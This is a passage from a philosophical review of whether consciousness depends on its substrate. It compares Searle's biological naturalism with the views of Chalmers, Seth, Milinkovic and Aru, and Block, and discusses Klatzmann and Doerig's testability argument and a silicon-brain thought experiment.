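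Seth concludes that we can understand human consciousness only in light of our nature as living organisms. He also draws a stronger conclusion, that consciousness itself depends on living material. He says the first is easier to defend, provided that predictive processing is a good theory. The argument for the second has a gap, because something that evolved to keep animals alive might work without serving that purpose. Farmers may have invented the calendar, for example, but it is just as accurate for people who grow nothing.

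Self-maintenance also fails to separate conscious systems from unconscious ones. Liver cells maintain themselves, and so do neurons under a general anaesthetic. Seth agrees that there can be life without consciousness. He suggests that conscious experience combines signals from the senses and the body to guide action that matters for survival, but he does not try to draw an exact boundary. Penfield's patients would be a hard case for Seth if Searle was right that they walked and drove while unconscious.

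Seth accepts that a robot could have real needs for energy and repair and could regulate itself to meet them, although it would not produce its own parts. If such a robot still could not be conscious, self-production must contribute something that self-regulation does not, and Seth has not shown what. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that the physical difference between regulation in a simulated body and in a biological one does not by itself show that consciousness needs biology.

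It is unclear whether Seth's key feature is a material or a form of organisation. He rejects the idea that only carbon-based life could be conscious. On one reading of his view, consciousness depends on functions that by definition involve particular materials, as digestion involves food. On the other, it depends directly on intrinsic properties of living matter, and he thinks this reading is closer to what Searle had in mind. Seth doesn't choose between them, because what looks like an intrinsic property at one level may turn out to be a pattern of organisation at a finer one. Given Searle's account of emergence, Seth's reading of Searle overstates the importance he gave to the material.

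Autopoiesis is a form of organisation, even though it consists in the continual replacement of material. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reports Nasuto and Bishop's argument that living neurons built into a computer merely as components would not automatically bring meaning with them, because they would no longer be part of the self-maintaining activity that gave them their significance in an organism. The computer would contain the right material but lack the right organisation. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Seth has since joined Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues in assuming that experience depends on a system's organisation and treating claims about the substrate as limits on what could have that organisation.

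On the role of the body, Seth stands between Searle and Thompson. He thinks that having a body and living in an environment are very important for consciousness, and perhaps necessary. He mentions cerebral organoids as a test case. These are small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, usually without a body or surroundings to interact with. If one turned out to be conscious, Thompson and Cosmelli would be wrong, but Seth could still say that consciousness is a property of living things.

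### A different kind of computation

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru focus on the brain itself and how its activity differs from a computer's. They call their position *biological computationalism* and place it between functionalism and biological naturalism. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, Milinkovic (2026) says that the brain's way of computing has three defining properties.

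The brain's computation is *hybrid*, because it combines separate events with continuous change. A neuron either fires a spike or does not, but smoothly varying voltages and chemical concentrations help determine when it fires, and its firing changes them in turn. Some neurons never fire and instead pass on a continuously varying voltage. In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru cite evidence from the 1990s that such a voltage can carry more information per second than a series of spikes.

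It is also *scale-inseparable*. The same program can run on many kinds of computer because engineers have put a fixed set of instructions between the software and the circuits. The brain has no such layer, and its ion channels, the branches of its single neurons, its circuits and whole-brain activity all affect one another, so changing the "hardware" changes the computation.

Finally, limits on energy shape everything the brain does. Milinkovic and Aru think that keeping the levels separate would take more energy than a brain has, so evolution reused the same processes at several scales. Seth describes a related argument about what Geoffrey Hinton has called mortal computation. Software can move from one machine to another because computers constantly correct errors to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. This takes energy, and brains use too little of it to be correcting errors in this way.

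Like Searle, Milinkovic and Aru deny that running the right program would be enough for consciousness, and they distinguish simulating the brain's activity from reproducing it. But Searle concluded that the brain is not intrinsically a computer, while they widen the meaning of "computation" to fit what the brain does. Milinkovic wants computation to be an intrinsic property of a system, not "an abstract description laid on top". Searle could accept most of this and object only that "computation" is a misleading name for the brain's causal processes.

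Their key feature is a form of organisation. Milinkovic says they are not making a "biology or nothing" argument, and that a system made of other materials might qualify if it computed in the same way. This makes their theory more specific than Searle's appeal to causal powers. It does not address the enactivists' complaint in detail, although Milinkovic expects an artificial system to need some coupling with its environment.

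Milinkovic and his colleagues also looked for one of the three properties in recordings of brain activity. They measured how closely the brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity, and found that the scales were more tightly integrated in waking people than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Under ketamine, integration sometimes stayed the same or rose. It was high in the first, drowsy stage of sleep and lower in deep sleep.

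These results matter because the other two properties cannot explain why people lose consciousness. A brain in deep sleep still combines spikes with continuous voltages and still has to save energy, so the integration of scales must explain the loss. The measurements only partly fit this idea. Integration was also lower in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, and in most frequency bands it was lower under a powerful psychedelic than in ordinary waking life. Integration may therefore track wakefulness better than consciousness. Milinkovic describes the three properties as "at best necessary" for consciousness and says his list is incomplete.

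Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, doubt that Milinkovic and Aru have shown even this much. Milinkovic and Aru point out that experience is unified, varied and continuous in time, and argue that the brain's way of computing suits it to produce such experience. Dror and colleagues reply that hybrid processing, inseparable scales and a limited energy supply might still be accidents of how consciousness arose in animals, not part of what it is. Clark raised the same question about the body, and it is most pressing for energy. If doctors could give a patient's brain unlimited glucose without altering how its neurons worked, the brain would no longer need to save energy, but there is no reason to think that the patient would lose consciousness. Scarcity may explain how the brain came to be organised as it is, even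 if consciousness does not now require scarcity.

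## Does the dispute come down to what counts as the substrate?

In his 1997 exchange with Chalmers in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that we might in principle build a conscious machine out of nonbiological materials, just as we can build an artificial heart that pumps blood. He did not hold, as critics sometimes suppose, that only living brains, or only things made of carbon compounds, can be conscious. He expected scientists to begin with synapses, peptides and ion channels, because these belong to the real mechanism they are studying. Later they might discover more general principles and no longer need to mention biology.

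Searle and his opponents agree that brains cause consciousness and that something else might also cause it. So perhaps they only seem to disagree, because they use "substrate" to mean different things.

The artificial heart helps Searle's opponents more than he seems to have noticed. It contains no muscle cells and resembles a natural heart in little except its effect on the blood. If an artificial brain could be like that, it might share very little of the fine detail of a real one. In 1980 Searle complained that strong AI treats cognition, unlike cell division, lactation and every other biological process, as independent of its biochemistry. But pumping blood is a biological process too, and a plastic pump can do it. The pump must actually push the blood, which a computer simulation of a heart would not do. The example therefore supports Searle's claim that simulating a brain is not enough,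 but not the idea that a replacement must closely resemble neurons.

### Is "causal powers" an empty phrase?

Searle held that a conscious machine need not contain neurons but must have causal powers equivalent to a brain's. Several critics thought that this failed to explain what the machine and the brain must have in common. Fodor had asked how a thought's chemical composition could help to make it a thought about a tree. The philosopher Richard Rorty, in *Searle and the special powers of the brain* (1980), compared Searle to an orthodox Catholic who knows in advance that an Anglican Eucharist lacks the special power of a Catholic one, however similar the two services are. Rorty suspected that the brain's powers would elude every new model of how the brain works, because Searle could always say that the model captured only a formal pattern and missed the mental content.

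Chalmers made the charge most directly in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the right causal powers are the powers to produce consciousness, which is "true, but trivial and entirely unhelpful". He added that he could happily accept Searle's slogan that the brain causes consciousness. The slogan leaves open which of the brain's properties are responsible and what laws connect them with experience.

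Searle replied that finding this out is a task for neurobiology, and that we can know the brain causes consciousness before we know how.

The phrase "causal powers" is less empty than the critics suggest. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". This explains nothing, but opium really does have such a power, and chemists later learned a lot about how it works. "Causal powers" can likewise refer to something that has yet to be explained. But knowing that opium has a dormitive power doesn't tell us whether some other plant has it too. Searle needs a way to tell which other things have the causal powers of brains when he says that rocks and thermostats are not even candidates for consciousness. He is probably right about thermostats, since they have almost nothing in common with brains. But the dispute is about machines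 that have a lot in common with brains, and his phrase doesn't help us decide whether they could be conscious.

Searle's argument against strong AI avoids this difficulty. He claims that a program as such has no causal powers beyond producing its own next step, so he does not have to say which powers produce a mind. The charge of emptiness damages his position only when he judges particular physical systems, such as a network of water pipes that copies the firing of every neuron.

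### Four meanings of "substrate"

Writers who say that consciousness depends on its substrate may have any of four things in mind.

| What "substrate" may mean | What a replacement must share with the brain | Who thinks that consciousness depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The material | The same elements and compounds | Not Searle, Chalmers, the Churchlands or Block |
| Fine-grained physical dynamics | The same kinds of process in and around the cells, such as the release of chemical transmitters | Block, as a serious possibility; Searle, in some passages |
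| Causal organisation at a coarser grain | Parts that affect one another as neurons do, whatever goes on inside them | Chalmers; the Churchlands, tentatively; Searle allows for it |
| Abstract computation | The same program, whatever runs it | Supporters of strong AI; Chalmers, only if the program specifies the brain's causal organisation |

A brain that has just died shows the difference between the material and the dynamics. It still consists of almost the same compounds, but most of its processes have stopped. So even someone who thinks the material is necessary for consciousness should not think it is enough.

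Campero and colleagues describe a theorist who thinks consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of carbon, and who would therefore deny that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being was conscious. They think this idea fits better with panpsychism, the view that some degree of consciousness is present throughout nature, than with biological theories. Someone with a biological view is more likely to say that carbon is a better building material. It forms stronger bonds than silicon, and when it oxidises it turns into a gas that can be breathed out, whereas silicon turns into sand. These differences may help explain why living things use carbon, but they give no reason to think that only carbon could support experience.

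Chalmers's place in the table depends on his guess that a description at the level of single neurons captures everything a brain is disposed to do. If it does not, he would have to choose a more detailed level of description. The Churchlands required the right architecture but did not claim to know which of the brain's causal powers a mind needs.

Searle is the hardest to place. He rejects abstract computation and does not insist on the material, but his remarks about the two meanings in between are in tension. If water pipes that copy every neuron firing can't understand Chinese, then the pattern of firing is not enough, and something finer must matter. But if scientists might one day abstract from the biology, the pattern could turn out to be what matters. Chandaria and colleagues present Searle as requiring the causal powers of *biological* tissue, which is a stronger requirement than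 the one he described to Chalmers.

### Is it a disagreement about grain?

Chandaria and colleagues suggest that theorists of consciousness disagree about which grain of description is critical. They borrow the idea of coarse-graining from statistical mechanics. Many different arrangements of gas molecules produce the same temperature and pressure, so a physicist who wants to know only those two quantities can treat all the arrangements as one state.

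We can apply this to minds. Let *s* and *t* stand for everything that goes on physically in two systems, and let *g* be a way of describing systems that leaves out some of the detail. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends only on what *g* keeps is committed to this:

If *g*(*s*) = *g*(*t*), the two systems have the same experiences.

The critical grain is the coarsest description for which this is true. A coarser one would group together systems whose experiences differ, and a finer one would include details that don't affect experience.

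Searle and Chalmers both accept the statement if *g* records everything down to the last molecule, since both think that molecular duplicates have the same experiences. Neither accepts it if *g* records only which outputs follow which inputs. They disagree at the level of neurons, where Chalmers accepts the statement and Searle does not. Locating the disagreement there turns a vague dispute about the substrate into a more precise question about how much detail matters.

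But the grain of a description is only how much detail it includes. It doesn't determine whether one thing could stand in for another at that level. Suppose someone copied a brain with beer cans, using separate cans for every molecule and making the cans affect one another in the corresponding pattern. The copy would match the brain's causal organisation at an extremely fine grain, but Searle would surely deny that it was conscious, and adding more detail would not change his mind. So whether the relevant pattern is enough, or the things that make it up matter too, is a separate question from how fine the pattern is.

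### Block's meat hypothesis

Ned Block discusses what makes up the pattern in his 2025 article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* The introduction to his interview on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape describes him as a long-standing defender of the view that consciousness involves more than the functional side of inputs and outputs. According to Chandaria and colleagues, the article distinguishes functional roles from their *realisers*. A role is a network of causal relations among inputs, internal states and outputs, and a realiser is the physical mechanism that plays the role. For example, an electrical circuit and a set of water pipes can both play the role of an "and" gate. Block calls features of the realiser that make no difference to the computation "subcomputational".

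In human beings, the roles and the realisers associated with consciousness always occur together, so we cannot tell from our own case which of them consciousness depends on. A sophisticated machine is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if the roles matter, but the animal may be the better candidate if the realisers matter, because its nerve cells work like ours. Block argues that researchers have not taken the second possibility, which he calls the meat hypothesis, seriously enough, though he does not claim to know which is correct.

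Block's main suggestion is that consciousness may depend on how neurons communicate. In most animals, electrical signals travel within a neuron, but chemicals usually carry the message from one neuron to the next. In comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, the nervous system is entirely electrical during at least one stage of life, except for chemical synapses where it meets the environment. Such electrical systems have not led to any animal that is a strong candidate for consciousness, whereas electrochemical ones have. Chemical signalling also produces waves of ions in the fluid around the neurons, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks such large-scale patterns may help to unify experience.

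This evidence is thin. It comes from one branch of the animal kingdom, and comb jellies also lack the large brains and complex behaviour of the animals we usually think of as conscious. If comb jellies aren't conscious, we can't tell whether that is due to the missing chemistry or the missing complexity. Chemical signalling might even have mattered because it allowed nervous systems to do more, in which case its contribution would lie in the role it plays.

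A realiser also has a role of its own. For example, a receptor on a neuron helps to determine when the neuron fires, and the receptor's parts help to determine how it responds to a chemical. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* reports that Block expects critics to say that the realisers are computational too. He answers that at some lower level we eventually reach something that is not computational. That may be true, but a functionalist can still ask whether this thing matters because of what it is or because of what it does to the things around it. Block accepts that other ions could in principle serve the same function as the sodium, potassium and calcium in our neurons. This brings him close to a functionalist who works at a very fine grain. His view differs from functionalism only if he holds that something could do everything the electrochemical mechanism does,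 at whatever grain, and still not produce consciousness.

### Type A and Type B

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask which of these views experiments could ever support. They use "biological naturalism" to mean that only biological systems can be conscious, a claim Searle did not make, and divide such views into two types. On Type A views, a machine could in principle process information exactly as a brain does and still not be conscious, because it would not be biological. On Type B views, biology matters because it allows a kind of information processing that nothing else can achieve.

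Klatzmann and Doerig argue that Type A views are untestable. Suppose surgeons replace a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that processes information in the same way. The patient insists that she is still conscious and gives the same results in every experiment. On a Type A view, her consciousness may still have changed or disappeared. But scientific tests for consciousness ultimately rely on what people say and do, and neither has changed in her case, so no experiment could support the Type A view. Chalmers uses a similar case, fading qualia, to argue that the loss of experience is implausible, whereas Klatzmann and Doerig argue only that nobody could detect it.

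Klatzmann and Doerig also give a real example, in which researchers implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported simple visual experiences. They say that a Type A theorist must always doubt such reports because the implant is not biological. But the electrodes stimulated living neurons, and a Type A theorist can say that those neurons produced the experience, just as they might have if the signal had come from a healthy eye. The example would be a problem for Type A views only if the implant had replaced the tissue on which the experience depends.

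Type B views are testable, but their supporters have to show both that only living systems can have the feature they choose and that it matters for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig illustrate the gap between these two claims with chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. A brain's voltages vary continuously, while a digital computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a computer could not follow the exact course of a chaotic process in the brain for long. Computers cannot follow the weather exactly either, but climate models are still useful because the models can reproduce the atmosphere's long-run statistical behaviour. A computer might capture what matters for consciousness in the same way. To rule this out, a Type B theorist would have to explain why the exact course of events matters.

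According to Klatzmann and Doerig, nobody has yet shown that consciousness requires a feature that machines cannot have. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, the branches on which they receive input, but nobody has shown that a machine could not combine signals in the same way. Other features may be very hard to build into machines, but nobody has shown that consciousness requires them.

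Klatzmann and Doerig point out that a Type B view and computational functionalism can both be true. This would be the case if consciousness required a certain kind of computation that only living tissue can carry out. They think Milinkovic and Aru's biological computationalism allows for this. Both views could also be false, since consciousness might depend on something that is neither computational nor found only in living things. Searle's position is compatible with that possibility, because he rejects the computational account and accepts that machines could be conscious.

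### Are reports the only evidence?

The case against Type A views depends on the premise that all tests of consciousness ultimately rely on reports and other behaviour. Searle's example of patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome who are paralysed but conscious looks like a counterexample. In some experiments, too, people do not have to report what they see, and researchers infer it from involuntary signs such as eye movements. Even the bispectral index, which Klatzmann and Doerig describe as a behavioural indicator, is a number that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity.

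These examples weaken the premise less than they seem to. Doctors presumably learned that some paralysed patients had been conscious when the patients recovered and told them. Researchers trust eye movements as a sign of what someone sees because the movements matched people's reports in other experiments. Scientists can use such methods to study consciousness without reports, but only because earlier reports showed that the methods work.

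A better objection is that scientists often draw conclusions about things they cannot test directly. Nobody has taken a sample from the centre of the sun, but physicists have a well-supported theory of what happens there. Neuroscientists might similarly find that people are conscious only when a certain chemical wave passes through the cortex. They could then infer that a patient whose chip had stopped the wave was no longer conscious, even if she said she was.

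Klatzmann and Doerig could answer that this evidence would not show whether the wave mattered or the information processing that normally goes with it. When the wave stops in an ordinary person, the processing must change too, or the person would keep reporting experiences.

That answer works equally well against their own side. A functionalist who says the chip patient is still conscious is also relying on ordinary cases, in which the processing and the biology occur together. The patient's reports don't help, because a Type A theorist predicts the same reports. So if no experiment could show that a Type A view is true, none could show that it is false. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that such a view could be true, but still conclude that what matters is what biology does, not what it is made of. Their argument supports only a sensible working rule, that scientists should believe people's reports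 unless they have a reason not to.

The classification also fits Searle badly. Klatzmann and Doerig call it exhaustive, because biological systems either have unique abilities to process information or do not. But they also describe Type A as the view that what matters is what biology is made of, not what it does. Searle thought neurons produce consciousness through what they do, as a stomach digests food, but he denied that they do this by processing information.

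Even so, the argument against Type A views raises a problem for Searle. He thought a machine could copy the brain's information processing without being conscious, and he also said scientists could test whether silicon had the right causal powers. If such a machine passed every test that a conscious person passes, it is unclear what else scientists could look for.

### What remains once both sides use the word in the same way

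If "substrate" means only the material, Searle and Chalmers can both say that consciousness does not depend on its substrate, and the charge that Searle was prejudiced in favour of carbon fails. If the word instead means whatever causal processes produce consciousness, both can say that consciousness obviously does depend on its substrate. The dispute is therefore partly verbal, but Searle and his opponents still disagree about several things whichever definition they use.

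Supporters of strong AI say that running the right program is enough for a mind. Searle says that no program could be enough, whatever the machine is made of, so his claim does not depend on what counts as the substrate. Chalmers agrees with strong AI only about programs that, when run, reproduce the causal organisation of a brain.

A separate disagreement is whether two systems that function in the same way must have the same experiences. Someone could accept that they must and still deny that a digital computer could be conscious. For example, Campero and colleagues mention theorists who think that the computation behind consciousness has to be analog, meaning that it uses continuously varying physical quantities instead of digits. These theorists doubt only that a digital computer could function like a brain in the relevant way. Searle's doubt is more basic, because he thinks that functioning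 in the same way might not be enough even if engineers could achieve it.

Chalmers and Searle also disagree about how to settle the matter. Chalmers relies on thought experiments about replacing neurons. Searle told him that "armchair theorizing" could not overturn what we know about human psychology, and he expected neurobiologists to find the causes of consciousness. But he rejected strong AI because of an argument that he thought no experiment could refute. And if Klatzmann and Doerig are right, neurobiology alone cannot settle the question about function, because two systems that function in the same way would give the same results in every test.

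The two sides might still be using the word "consciousness" differently. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel assumes that people who disagree about conscious machines are not merely disagreeing about how to apply the word. That assumption is safe for Searle and Chalmers, who both use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience. It is less safe for Searle and Dennett, who disagree about what there is to explain.

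### A silicon copy of a brain

Imagine that engineers make a silicon copy of a woman's brain, with one chip for every neuron. Each chip receives the same signals as the neuron it copies and sends the same signals at the same moments, but nothing inside it corresponds to an ion channel or a chemical transmitter. The copy controls a body like the woman's. When somebody steps on its foot, it cries out and says that its foot hurts.

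Everyone can accept this description, and can also agree that the copy differs from the woman's brain in its material and fine-grained physical dynamics but matches its causal organisation at the level of neurons. That leaves nothing to dispute about the word "substrate", but they would still disagree about whether the copy is in pain. Chalmers would say it is, provided the level of neurons is fine enough. The Churchlands would probably expect it to think. Block would say it may lack something necessary for consciousness. Searle would say it depends on whether the chips have the right causal powers, though his remarks about replacing a whole brain with chips suggest he would doubt that they do.

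The copy may be impossible to build. Campero and colleagues summarise Rosa Cao's argument that a neuron's functions depend on its material. A neuron responds to many chemicals, and its responses vary across the cell and depend on its history. It also constantly changes its connections. Cao thinks the laws of nature, not just present technology, limit what could do all this.

For example, the anaesthetic propofol acts on proteins in the membranes of neurons. A dose would make the woman unconscious but would not affect the chips, which lack these proteins. The copy is therefore not disposed to behave exactly as she does, so Chalmers's principle does not apply to it. The engineers could add a propofol detector and program each chip to work out how the drug would have affected the neuron it replaced. They would then have to do the same for every hormone, nutrient and poison that affects the brain.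 The copy would reflect more and more of the brain's molecular detail without containing the molecules.

If Cao is right that nobody could finish this work, Searle and Chalmers have no actual machine to disagree about. Otherwise, they would disagree as before. Chalmers would say that the copy functions exactly as the woman's brain does and so has her experiences. Searle could say that the chips merely calculate what her molecules would have done, and that calculating the effects of a process does not reproduce its causal powers.

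Neuroscientists could still narrow the disagreement by finding out which molecular processes change how neurons affect one another. An accurate copy would have to reproduce the effects of all these processes, so a critic who pointed to a missing effect would show only that the copy was not yet accurate. To deny that the finished copy was conscious, Searle or Block would have to say that experience depends either on a molecular process that makes no difference to how neurons affect one another, or on how a process produces its effects and not just on what those effects are.
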